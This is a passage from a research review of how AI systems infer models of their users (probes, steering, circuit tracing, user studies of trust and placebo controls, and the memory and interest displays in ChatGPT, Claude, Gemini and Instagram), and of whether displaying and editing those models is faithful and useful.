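The critique leaves open whether LLaMa2Chat has a user model. The invented users' messages were written to reveal their attributes, so a probe could score 98% on age whether the network represented the user's age or only the words that gave it away. To tell which, researchers would need conversations in which the attribute can be inferred from what the user says but not from telltale words. "Grandchildren" is a telltale word because a classifier can learn that people who use it tend to be older. If a user says in 2026 that she started school the year the Berlin Wall fell, working out that she is in her early forties takes knowledge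 and arithmetic.

Garg's result also shows why accuracy is a poor test of faithfulness. If a designer replaced TalkTuner's probes with the text classifier, the dashboard would be about as accurate on these conversations as before, even though it would no longer contain any information from inside the chatbot.

### What changing the activations adds

The better evidence for TalkTuner comes from steering, which shows that the directions the probes found affect what the chatbot writes. TalkTuner's control vectors changed the answers to at least 28 of the 30 test questions about each attribute. Garg's critique does not explain this result, because a text classifier can't change a chatbot's answers.

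It is less clear that the network uses those directions to represent its user in an ordinary conversation. Pushing the activations towards "upper status" might strengthen everything associated with luxury, and the chatbot would then recommend expensive cars even if it had no representation of a wealthy user. TalkTuner also displays readings from one set of vectors and makes the user's edits with another. The reading vectors also influence the chatbot's answers, but pinning "male" doesn't edit the quantity behind the displayed percentage.

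A reading can also change while the system's behaviour stays the same. In the film recommender, Mamie and van den Bergh added a vector to the activations that represented the profile, pushing them from romance towards crime. The probe's probability that the user preferred crime rose from 6% to 100%, but the average rank of crime items moved by no more than 0.2 places out of 330. They point out that the probe's response was partly guaranteed, because the vector was the difference between the two groups that the probe had learned to distinguish. Similarly, Choi and colleagues' middle-layer decoder reported a new country that had little effect on the chatbot's behaviour.

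If a dashboard's percentage jumps after an edit, that shows only that the edit reached the probe. Better evidence that the chatbot acts on what the display shows would be that the edit changes its answers more than an equally strong edit in a random direction does.

### Reading and writing with the same representation

Holmov and colleagues made comparisons with random pushes in tests of Belief Self-Distillation, a method that trains a single compact representation of the user for both reading and editing. It uses two copies of the same language model and leaves the weights of both unchanged:

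1. **Ask about the user.** After a conversation, the researchers ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user, such as her likely income level. They vary the wording and the order of the options, then average the probabilities. The result is the model's belief about each attribute, whether or not it is true of the user.
2. **Read.** A matrix A, called the read map, compresses the activations h from one layer into 128 numbers: v = Ah.
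3. **Write.** The second copy receives a question about the user but not the conversation. A matrix B, called the write map, converts the 128 numbers into a change that the researchers add to this copy's activations: new activations = old activations + Bv.
4. **Train both maps.** The researchers adjust A and B to make the second copy's answers match the belief from the first step as closely as possible. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

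The second copy never receives the conversation, so any information about the user has to pass through the 128 numbers.

Holmov and colleagues applied the method to three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The data included about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts. Five of the 13 attributes they chose were social or demographic, such as gender and income. The others included emotional state, trust in AI and intent.

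In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the 128 numbers predicted the model's own answers 77% of the time. A probe trained on the full activations, which contain 32 times as many numbers, did so 80% of the time, and one trained on random vectors did so 41% of the time. A text classifier like Garg's would be a harder baseline to beat than random vectors, because it uses what the user wrote, and the model's beliefs also depend on that text.

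The researchers then tried to change the beliefs. For each of 86 pairs of values, such as male and female, they calculated the average difference between the two groups and pushed the activations in that direction. They compared pushes through the new representation with ordinary steering, which calculates the difference from the full activations, and with random directions. The table gives the share of the model's answers about the user that flipped:

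| Model | Belief Self-Distillation | Ordinary steering | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The advantage depended partly on where the write map put the change. When Holmov and colleagues replaced the map with a random one, the original map did better for 85 of the 86 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, 62 in Qwen3-8B and 71 in OLMo-3-7B.

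This is stronger evidence of an editable user model than TalkTuner provides, but most of it concerns the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. The two maps had learned to reproduce the same kind of answers. For ordinary requests, the researchers give a few examples, such as a story with a changed protagonist and a different film recommendation. A dashboard would need systematic tests on the kinds of advice its users ask for. All three models are also much smaller than the leading commercial chatbots.

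Edits also changed attributes other than their targets. In Llama-3.1-8B, 37% of the answers about the other 12 attributes flipped, or four or five attributes per edit. A user who changed her gender on a dashboard might therefore also change the chatbot's estimate of her income or mood. A display that updated only the entry she edited would hide this, so a designer should measure every attribute again after each edit and highlight any that changed.

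The 128 numbers were also very similar across conversations, which is another problem for a display. Their average corresponds to a default user who is male, European, middle-income and apolitical, although the probes' confidence in these attributes was not very high. A dashboard that displayed "male" after a question about train times might be showing this default rather than anything inferred from the conversation. TalkTuner starts each attribute at "unknown", which is better as long as the display can separate defaults from inferences.

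### Probes trained on artificial clues

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on artificial messages work on natural conversations. They wrote 15,000 short messages that stated or hinted at an attribute before an unrelated request, such as "I don't have much money" followed by a question about tax returns. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on these messages had a macro-F1 score of 0.99 on similar messages but 0.43 on natural conversations. Macro-F1 gives each possible value of an attribute equal weight, and guessing would score about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on other natural conversations and 0.72 on the artificial messages. Probes trained on the artificial messages showed the same steep drop in the other two models.

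The drop may overstate how badly such probes work, because the two tests defined the correct answer differently. It was the attribute in the clue for artificial messages, but the model's own answer about the user for natural conversations, and only the probes trained on natural conversations had learned to predict those answers. TalkTuner's training data also differ from both sets, because they are whole conversations with invented users. We therefore can't infer from the size of the drop how much accuracy TalkTuner would lose in ordinary use, but the drop does show that a near-perfect score on invented users is weak evidence that a dashboard will work for real ones.

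### Should users be able to edit every field?

The most consequential attribute that Holmov and colleagues studied was the user's inferred intent, which influenced whether the model refused a harmful request.

A dashboard that let users edit every field could therefore let them weaken a safeguard. A designer could show the inferred intent but make it read-only, or let the user add an explanation that the chatbot considers along with the rest of the conversation. Locking one field may not be enough if edits to other fields affect it, so the designer would also need to check that the permitted edits don't change what the chatbot refuses to do.

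Hiding the field would avoid this problem, but someone whom the chatbot had wrongly classed as hostile would then get unhelpful answers and have no way to find out why. A read-only entry with a way to dispute it would at least let them see the mistake.

### Tracing the neurons behind an answer

A probe is used to find any pattern in the activations that accompanies an attribute, whereas circuit tracing starts from an answer and is used to find the parts of the network that produced it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues trace circuits made of individual neurons. They score each neuron by multiplying its activation by an estimate of how strongly the answer depends on it, and keep the neurons with the highest scores. They then set all the other neurons to their average activations. If the network's behaviour barely changes, the chosen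 neurons account for that behaviour. In a grammar task that required choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are", about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were nearly enough to reproduce the network's behaviour.

The researchers also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the trace, they found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. When they suppressed the group associated with Texas, the model named the capital of a different state. A displayed user model would need comparable evidence that the system acts on it. If a display showed that a chatbot had inferred a funeral, suppressing the neurons behind that inference should change the hotel advice.

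Arora and colleagues extended the method to user modelling, which earlier work on circuit tracing had not studied. They count this case as further evidence that the method finds useful structure. To find the neurons related to a property, they label each example and compare each neuron's contribution to the answer in examples with and without that property. Each neuron's score is the probability that its contribution is higher in a randomly chosen example with the property than in one without it. A score of 0.5 means the neuron doesn't distinguish the two groups, while 0 or 1 means it separates them perfectly.

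Measuring a neuron's contribution to the answer, and not just its activation, brings the reading closer to what the system acts on. The neuron might still be responding to a telltale word, so researchers also need to change its activation and see how the answer changes, as Choi and colleagues did with selected neurons.

Neurons also need labels before they can appear on a dashboard, and automatic descriptions can be misleading. In an addition task, one neuron contributed to the answer almost only when the sum ended in 7, but its description referred to the format of years in texts about US presidents. A dashboard using that description would show the user a neuron that did influence the answer, but with the wrong explanation.

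### When a second model makes the guess

OnGoal's list of goals can be accurate without telling the user anything about the chatbot's internal state. One test is to replace the chatbot and keep the user's messages the same. OnGoal infers goals from those messages, so its list shouldn't change, and a list that doesn't change can't be showing what each chatbot has inferred. The list may still help the user check the answers, which is what OnGoal's coloured marks are for.

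The network that predicted agents' moves in Overcooked would do better on this test. Its developers trained it on the agents' behaviour, so its arrows should differ from one agent to another, and a player can compare them with what the agent does next. But the arrows would become outdated if the developers retrained the agent without updating the predictor.

A designer can make a goal list more faithful by including it in the chatbot's instructions, so that the user's edits could affect the next answer. The list would then be an input, like the film recommender's profile, and would need the same check. If the traveller changes "wedding" to "funeral", the hotel suggestions should change, not just the sentence that introduces them.

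Choi and colleagues' decoder combines information from activations with a second model's guess. To check whether an answer comes from the activations, a designer can run the decoder on the same question with activations from an unrelated conversation. If it still outputs "a funeral" when the activations come from a discussion of tax returns, that answer must have come from the question or the decoder.

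## Do people judge and correct the system better when they see its model of them?

A display that shows exactly what a system acts on can still fail to help, because users may accept a wrong entry or change a correct one. User studies often report that people liked a display or trusted the system more after seeing it, but these findings don't show whether people caught the system's mistakes.

### Four outcomes

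| Outcome | How to measure it | What one study found |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the display | Ask people whether they want it | TalkTuner's users rated their wish to see the chatbot's user model 6.11 out of 7 |
| Understanding the system | Ask people to predict what it will do | A display of six chatbot traits improved people's ability to anticipate and evaluate its behaviour by about a third of a standard deviation |
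| Trusting it to the right degree | Check whether people accept its right entries and reject its wrong ones | OnGoal's users gave the chatbot higher ratings for meeting their goals, but the system's own evaluations showed no improvement |
| Getting better results | Measure time, errors, scores or learning | Arrows showing an agent's next moves raised the reward in four of five Overcooked kitchens |

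Average trust is a misleading measure of whether people trust a system to the right degree. Suppose the flight site shows a traveller 100 entries about herself, of which 80 are right. If she accepts all 100, she judges 80 correctly. If she looks more closely, accepting 72 of the right entries and rejecting 15 of the 20 wrong ones, she judges 87 correctly, but she would probably report less trust on a questionnaire.

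Her corrections can also make the user model worse. Let a be the share of entries that are right, c the share of wrong entries that she puts right, and f the share of right entries that she spoils. After her edits, the share of right entries is:

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

A user's edits make the system's model of her more accurate only if c/f is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the share of entries that are already right, c is the share of wrong entries she fixes, and f is the share of right entries she makes wrong. If 80% of the entries are right, c must be more than four times f, and if 95% are right, it must be more than 19 times f. This is easy to achieve for facts such as her age or destination, because she will almost never make a right entry wrong. It is much harder for claims about her personality or long-term goals.

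### Accepting profiles that could fit anyone

Psychologists have known since 1949 that people readily see themselves in vague descriptions, a tendency called the Barnum effect, according to *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024). People often rate the same description more favourably if they think it is personal. An entry such as "You want to succeed without neglecting the people close to you" would fit most users of an assistant, so their agreement with it would not show that the assistant had inferred anything.

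*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would believe fictitious predictions about their own behaviour. In the study, 238 people played a simulated investment game, then read predictions about how they would invest in future, supposedly from AI, astrology and personality psychology. Half the participants received positive predictions and half negative ones.

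Participants rated the validity of the predictions on a seven-point scale. For a woman with a bachelor's degree who received positive predictions, the researchers' statistical model estimated a rating of 5.10 for the AI prediction. Astrological predictions scored 0.66 points lower, and predictions from personality psychology scored about the same as those from AI. Negative predictions scored 1.19 points lower than positive ones, which would put the AI prediction at 3.91, just below the middle of the scale. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones, and more analytical thinkers were not significantly more sceptical.

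The study measured belief and included no genuine predictions, so it doesn't show whether people would have rated those higher. For an editable user model, the gap between ratings of positive and negative predictions matters more. If people judge displayed entries in the same way, they will tend to keep flattering entries that are wrong and delete accurate ones they dislike.

People may also leave an entry alone when they think it is wrong. Warshaw, Matthews and colleagues showed people a profile of their personality and values that a program had derived from their social media posts (*Can an algorithm know the "real you"?*, 2015). All but one of the 18 volunteers agreed that the program had captured their personality, according to Good Times' *You Are What You Post*. These were the program's real results, so the volunteers may have agreed because the profiles were accurate. A fairer test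 would have included some profiles that belonged to other people.

Warshaw and colleagues report that participants felt unqualified to make significant changes to their profiles because they trusted the "expert" algorithm. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, add that participants hesitated even when they disagreed with the profile or found it unflattering. One said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am." People who defer to the system in this way may correct almost nothing, even when the interface lets them edit every entry.

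These volunteers' behaviour was also a poor guide to what they liked. Ten of the 17 shared their profile in a mock job application, although many disliked sharing it. They feared that refusing would make them look as if they were hiding something, and that companies would use the information anyway.

Springer and colleagues went further and tested a system with no accuracy at all. Twelve people wrote about recent events that had affected them emotionally, beside a meter that supposedly assessed how positive or negative their writing was. The meter moved at random, with a slight drift in one direction, whenever the person typed a word of more than four letters. Participants gave its accuracy a median rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Several had tested it by typing cheerful words and watching the meter. One excused a mismatch by writing, "I did not give it enough to work with."

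Twelve people are too few for a reliable average, and the researchers adjusted the meter between the first four sessions. But many participants were willing to assume the meter was right, even though its needle moved at random and they knew their own moods better than anyone else could.

### The same problem with language models

Language models make the Barnum effect harder to study, because they can write false claims that are specific as well as plausible. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes a way to measure how language models fabricate details about their users. The researchers give a model a few facts about a user and ask it for something personal, such as a dating profile, a birthday present or a description of the user's home. A second language model then extracts every claim about the user and compares it with the facts. If the first model knows only that someone is a nurse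 who likes hiking, it has no evidence for "muddy boots by your front door", even if that detail happens to be true.

This method tests the model's claims, but researchers also need to test how readily people accept claims inferred for someone else. In the study of Tempo, the system that infers life goals from screenshots, participants gave 80% of the goals a positive score for accuracy. Suppose a repeat of the study mixed in goals inferred for other people, and participants accepted 65% of those. Only 15 percentage points of the agreement would then reflect how well the goals fitted the individual.

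Linking each entry to its evidence, as Tempo and OnGoal do, is only a partial remedy because it doesn't protect people who don't want to follow the links. Links should help most by showing which entries have no evidence, so the interface can mark those entries as guesses.

### Controls that do nothing

Giving people a control can please them even if it doesn't work. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues added a slider labelled "popularity" to a Twitter feed. The slider raised people's satisfaction with the feed by about one point on a seven-point scale, even when it only shuffled the posts. Participants easily found ways to explain why the posts matched the setting.

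*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger study that found a much smaller effect. The researchers assigned 762 US adults to browse a feed for a minute with a working slider, a placebo slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. A follow-up analysis of 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds also found little difference.

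Hsu and colleagues suggest that the original slider may have had a real benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues showed ten posts at a time, so people could move the slider to see more. In the newer study, people could keep scrolling.

Only 28% of people given the placebo slider used it, which also limited its average effect. Among those who did, the estimated chance of a high score for feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%, and that feeling led to greater satisfaction. People who had a slider but didn't use it were no more satisfied. The results fit the idea that people expect a control to improve the feed and then see the improvement they expected.

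Other research also suggests that the illusion of control is weaker than psychologists once thought. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they wanted.

These studies measured how satisfied and in control people felt, so they don't show whether people could detect a broken control if it mattered to them. With a user model, the risk that a broken control goes unnoticed depends on how visible its effects are. A traveller who changes "wedding" to "funeral" and still sees gift shops has reason to suspect the control. But if she turns off "prefers cheap", she may never learn whether the ranking changed, because she can't see the results she would have received otherwise.

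A chatbot's answers usually vary from one attempt to the next, and TalkTuner generates a new answer after every edit. A user could therefore move a control that did nothing, see a different answer, and credit the control for the change. None of the three versions in TalkTuner's user study had inactive controls. A version with them would show how much of people's enthusiasm for the controls depended on what the controls did.

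### Explanations that explain nothing

In a social psychology experiment, Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if they heard no reason and 94% agreed if they heard that the person was in a rush. 93% agreed if the person said "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why they should go first.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tried the same idea with a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants received no explanations. Ten received empty ones, such as that the app asked for the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten were told which quantities the app supposedly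 calculated and how certain it was.

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The second row measures people's feeling of understanding, which they evidently had without learning anything about the algorithm. The third row is more worrying for interfaces that display a user model. Everyone knew that the mother disliked salad, but some participants disregarded this because the app promised a better result. With ten people per group, the difference between zero and four could be due to chance. The app was also a mock-up with no working algorithm, so even the informative explanations described calculations that never happened.

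Other experiments found that poor explanations lowered people's trust in a system. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's predictions when given plausible explanations that did not reflect how it worked than when given none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

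The content of the explanations may account for the disagreement. "Because the algorithm takes them into account" gives the reader nothing to dispute, whereas people can compare an explanation of why a song won with what they hear. If this is right, a display should make claims specific enough for the user to reject, such as "You sorted your last three searches by price" rather than "based on your activity."

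Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare a real explanation with no explanation and with one that contains no information. The Overcooked study included a similar control by showing one group random predictions. Most studies of displayed user models have no such control, so the higher trust they report could be partly due to having any display at all.

### When detail lowers confidence

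A detailed display can also expose errors that people would otherwise miss. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) replaced the random mood meter with a working one, which assigned each of 600 words a positive or negative weight and added up the weights as people typed. The working meter was still crude. In tests, it explained a quarter of the variation in people's moods and was off by about 16 points on average on a 100-point scale.

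Forty-one people recruited online wrote about an emotional experience. Some saw only a meter's overall reading of their writing, while others also saw each word highlighted in a colour that showed its effect on that reading. The researchers then asked them how accurate the meter was. They also calculated a mismatch, the difference between each person's own view of the writing and the reading that person remembered.

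According to their statistical model, highlighting the words changed the accuracy rating by:

1.06 × mismatch − 1.41

When the meter agreed with the person, the highlighting lowered the person's rating of it by 1.4 points. The highlighting made no difference when the mismatch was about 1.3 points, and it raised the rating by 0.7 when the mismatch was 2 points. People who already thought the meter worked began to notice mistakes, such as a positive score for "thrilled" in "I was not thrilled", while those who thought it had failed could see that it was at least responding to their words.

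The lower ratings were arguably an improvement. Most participants rated this crude meter "accurate" or "very accurate", so those who lost some confidence may have ended up closer to the truth. The higher ratings are harder to defend, since those people had just seen an incorrect reading. Without the highlighting, the greater the mismatch, the lower people rated the meter's accuracy (a correlation of −0.90). With it, the correlation fell to −0.18, which was not statistically significant. The highlighting had drawn people's attention away from whether the reading was right and toward how the meter had produced it.

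The highlighting did help people understand the system. In an earlier study with 12 participants, only half of those who saw the overall reading alone worked out how the meter operated. One of the others thought it might be responding to tone of voice or moving at random. When people in this group later saw the coloured words, their explanations became more accurate. Understanding and confidence therefore moved in different directions for some people, and a questionnaire that covered only one would have been misleading.

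### What tutoring software adds

Tutoring software can provide evidence that most other displays lack, because a test at the end of a course measures what students have learned. SQL-Tutor's evaluation found learning benefits. A student can benefit from its coloured bars without judging whether they are exactly right. A mostly red bar directs her to a topic, and the exercises soon show whether she needed the practice.

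How many students open the learner model affects what a trial can detect. If 30% of a class opens it and those students gain 10 marks, the class average rises by 3 marks. Comparing students who opened the model with those who didn't could mislead, since keener students may be more likely to open it. A fair trial assigns access at random, compares whole groups, and records use separately. Hsu and colleagues analysed their sliders similarly and found that having a slider and using it had different effects.

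Some tutors negotiate changes to the learner model instead of accepting them at once. The formula for corrections shows why this could help. Suppose 80% of a tutor's entries are right, and a student fixes half of the wrong ones but spoils a fifth of the right ones. The share of right entries falls to 74%. If the tutor asks a few questions before accepting each change, and this blocks three quarters of the mistaken edits but none of the good ones, the share rises to 86% instead.

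An assistant can't quiz a user to find out whether she is going to a funeral. It could show her the evidence for its guess and ask her to confirm her correction, but if she insists, it has no good reason to overrule her. People who defer to the algorithm, as Warshaw's volunteers did, might drop a valid correction even if the assistant asks politely for confirmation.

### Living up to the label

People can also change to fit what a system displays about them. Hsu and colleagues describe an experiment from around 2014 in which the dating site OkCupid told some pairs of users that they were highly compatible, whatever their real scores. These users were almost twice as likely to start and sustain a conversation as those told their compatibility was low. A developer who judged the scores by how many pairs kept talking would have concluded that the false scores were accurate.

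Labels can also affect feelings. Springer and colleagues cite research in which false feedback about people's stress changed how stressful they found a difficult task. An assistant that displays "You are anxious about this trip" might therefore make its user more anxious, and her next messages would support the label.

A displayed goal could influence someone in the same way by acting as an anchor, a starting point that pulls later judgements towards it. In research on recommender systems that Hsu and colleagues cite, people who saw a rating for an item moved their own rating towards it. Someone who has not decided between a quiet holiday and a busy one may drift towards whichever one the assistant shows. To measure this, researchers could ask half the participants to write down their goal before they see the display and the other half afterwards. If the second group's goals are closer to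 the system's guess, the display has probably influenced them.

Showing several guesses instead of one might reduce anchoring. When Belsare and colleagues tested this with a robot arm, showing every candidate object worked no better than showing only the most likely one. But their participants were shelving groceries and sorting recycling, so they already knew what they wanted. We can learn little from this result about people who are still making up their minds, who are the most open to anchoring.

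### Writing for the meter

The meter in Springer and Whittaker's second study had no button for correcting its reading, so some people changed their writing to influence it. Seventeen of the 41 participants said they had done this. Changing their writing didn't significantly affect how accurate they thought the meter was, but it would affect any system that later learned from their text.

Some people have good reasons to edit what they write to control what it reveals about them. Xu, Gou and colleagues (2017), in *Raising Awareness of Conveyed Personality In Social Media Traces*, built a tool that shows users what impression their old posts may give of their personality and lets them modify the posts. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites research showing that people struggle to anticipate what a language model can infer from their text. That research recommends rewriting messages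 to block some inferences. A live display of the user model would make this easier because a user could see which sentence had revealed her income and remove it.

The same display could also help someone deceive the system. If the flight site offered discounts to students, a traveller could try different phrases until "student" appeared. Muralidhar (2025), in *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design*, concluded from a design for Notion's AI assistant that its explanations should not expose too much, because users could game the system. But hiding the evidence for an entry also takes away an honest user's best way to check it. The flight site could leave the inferred entry visible and require proof of student status for the discount.

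### Showing less, and later

A live display competes with the task for the person's attention. In Springer and Whittaker's first study, 8 of the 12 participants looked at the meter more than five times while writing a text of at least 100 words. One solution is to prompt people only when their input would change an important decision. The study of a robot that prompted people through a wristband offers some support for this, because participants did better at a second task whenever they wore the wristband.

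Another solution is to keep the details hidden until the user asks for them. Half of the participants in Springer and Whittaker's first study saw only the overall reading while they wrote. They could then press a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" to see the highlighted words. One participant, who had dismissed the meter as inaccurate, saw from the details that it had erred by counting "my best friend" as positive in a passage about the friend's arrest. The details undermined a theory that another participant had already formed about how the meter worked.

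With the button, people weren't distracted while they were writing, but they still lost confidence afterwards. The experiment also had them press it, so the study can't show how many people would do so on their own. Those who most need the details may be the least likely to ask for them, because a wrong entry that sounds right gives them no reason to look.

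## What do commercial products show, and what does the law require?

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people read and edit some of what the systems store about them, and Instagram lists the topics it infers a person likes. These are explicit user models, kept as text or labels. Unlike TalkTuner, these displays don't show what a chatbot has inferred about its user within a single conversation.

| Product, late 2026 | Content | What people can change | What may stay hidden |
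|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory | Stated facts, inferred preferences and some inferred goals | Correct or delete entries | Details missing from the summary, and some influences on an answer |
| Claude memory | Facts and working context, sorted by topic | Edit or delete any topic | Material in old chats that Claude can search |
| Gemini memory | Saved instructions and a summary of what Gemini understands about the person | Add, correct or delete details | Possibly some insights from past chats |
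| Instagram's Your Algorithm | Inferred interests and ones the person has added | Ask for more or less of a topic | Lower-ranked interests and the recommender's internal numbers |
| Google's My Ad Center | Advertising topics, brands and some inferred attributes | Change or turn off entries | Other data that affects which ads appear |

### Chatbot memory

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two versions of ChatGPT's memory. The older one keeps a list of separate memories, while the newer one continually updates a summary that can draw on past chats, files and connected services such as Gmail. OpenAI says the summary can leave out details. A list of sources below an answer may identify the chat or email that contributed to it, but this list can also be incomplete.

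Suppose the traveller has told ChatGPT about the funeral and now wants that information removed. If she selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT should mention the funeral less often, but the original chat remains. If she deletes only the chat, a separate saved memory may remain. To remove the information fully, she has to delete the memory and the chat, then check the summary, her files and any connected apps.

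Anthropic made Claude's memory easier to inspect on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). The memory is now a set of short files. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who corrects a company's old name in one file, so that every new conversation should use the right name. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that the list contains everything Claude remembers. But on paid plans Claude can also search old chats, so a fact the traveller has deleted from memory could still turn up in an answer. The conversation does show these searches, with links to the chats Claude used.

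Claude doesn't save information about sensitive topics such as health or religion unless the user turns on a setting, and it never saves some details, such as immigration status. Gemini may use sensitive information from the user's chats whenever its memory is on, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

Gemini uses past chats to generate "personalised insights", and eligible users can view and edit a memory summary. However, Google tells people to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop using something in it, which suggests that editing the summary may not be enough. If the information is also in a connected app, the user must delete the chats and disconnect the app, according to an older Google help page. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says that the "Your saved info" label on answers occasionally appears by mistake.

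### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is an audit of ChatGPT's saved memories, conducted independently of OpenAI. Eighty people, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their ChatGPT histories and donated them to the researchers. Sixty-five of the histories contained memories, 2,050 in total. Only 4% of these memories followed a message with an explicit request, such as "remember" or "note that", and ChatGPT saved the rest without being asked.

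Fifty-two percent of the memories recorded something about the person's state of mind. Of these, 73% recorded a desire, which could be a preference, an aspiration or a goal. Some were guesses. When one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", although the person could have been choosing music for someone else. Another asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT saved the goal of improving his energy levels through diet.

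Most memories stayed close to what people had written. A language model compared each memory with the person's full history and classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing it, 14% as following logically from it, and 9% as having weak support or none. The history included earlier memories, so some of the support may have come from ChatGPT's own notes. The researchers also found health details and other legally sensitive data in 7% of the memories, although OpenAI's policy was not to save such information without a request. That figure is approximate because the model that labelled the legal categories matched human annotators only 74% of the time.

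The audit compares the older list of saved memories with what people had said. It doesn't show whether ChatGPT later used an entry, or stopped using it after the person deleted it. Auditors could find out by changing one entry and comparing ChatGPT's answers before and after.

### Topics in a feed

Instagram launched Your Algorithm in December 2025 and had extended it to all its main feeds by June 2026, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). Users see an AI-generated summary of their interests and can add a topic or ask for more or less of one. Some posts carry a label such as "From Running", which shows the interest that led to the post. TikTok's Manage Topics tool shows less of what the system has inferred, because users choose from generic categories such as travel, as Search Engine Land points out.

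*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta researchers, describes the system behind Your Algorithm. A language model proposes interests from a person's recent activity. The system then searches her history for events that support each interest and keeps the interests with at least three. The screen shows only the highest-ranked interests, and even the full list is only part of what the recommender has learned about her.

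In one study, 393 people rated 7,261 of their displayed interests and judged about 88.5% accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected content they had viewed without being personally interested in it. In a separate test of the language model, 81% of the first ten interests it generated matched ones that users had confirmed or added, but those ten covered only 29% of the users' interests.

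Edits do have an effect. On the day people added new interests, they got a matching video for an average of 79.6% of them. In a randomised experiment, Meta switched off the parts of the system that respond to additions, and this share fell by 33.5 percentage points. The two measurements used slightly different definitions, but together they suggest that people would have got a matching video for about 46% of their new interests anyway. Someone who adds "painting" and then sees a video about painting therefore can't tell whether her edit caused it.

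An added interest also changes which videos the recommender considers, not just how it ranks them. In the experiment, the search for matching videos accounted for 13.7 of the 33.5 points, more than any other part, although the split depends on the order in which Meta removed the parts. The evidence on unwanted topics is more limited. With an extra filter for similar posts, unwanted topics reappeared 11.8% less often on the same day, but we can't tell from a relative reduction how often they still came back.

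People liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched interests they had added, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. They also spent 10% less time on the matching recommendations. A company that earns money from viewing time may therefore have a reason to weaken a control that its users appreciate. All these figures come from Meta's study of its own product, so an outside replication would be valuable.

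### Advertising profiles

Ad settings pages were an earlier way to show people what a company had inferred about them. Google's My Ad Center, which opened in 2022, lets people adjust ad topics and brands and see inferred categories such as education or relationship status. These entries describe what might interest an advertiser, so they are a poor guide to what a person is currently trying to do.

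*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015) independently tested an earlier version, Google's Ad Settings, using automated browsers as simulated users. When the browsers visited websites about substance abuse, the ads changed but the settings page did not. Changing the gender on the page did affect the ads, and browsers set to "male" saw more ads for a service that coached people for highly paid jobs. The page therefore let users influence their ads but did not show all the information used to choose them. Google has since replaced the page, so the result may not describe the current one.

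### What ordinary writing gives away

People reveal things about themselves without stating them. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, used Reddit comments by people who had disclosed their gender, country, age or personality type on the site. They used a small language model to convert the comments into lists of numbers, then trained simple classifiers on these. The final experiments covered more than a million comments.

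The average improvement in macro-F1 over always guessing the most common group was 0.25 for both gender and living in the United States, and 0.24 for being under 25. Macro-F1 gives each group equal weight. The four personality traits were harder to predict, with average improvements of 0.20 to 0.23.

These numbers are easy to misread as accuracy. If a sample is half men and half women, always guessing "man" gives a macro-F1 of 0.33. An improvement of 0.25 raises that to 0.58, but tossing a coin would score about 0.50. One comment therefore gives a weak signal, but combining several can strengthen it. If a classifier labels 58% of comments correctly and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over 25 comments by the same person will be right about 79% of the time. One person's comments are not independent, so the gain would probably be smaller.

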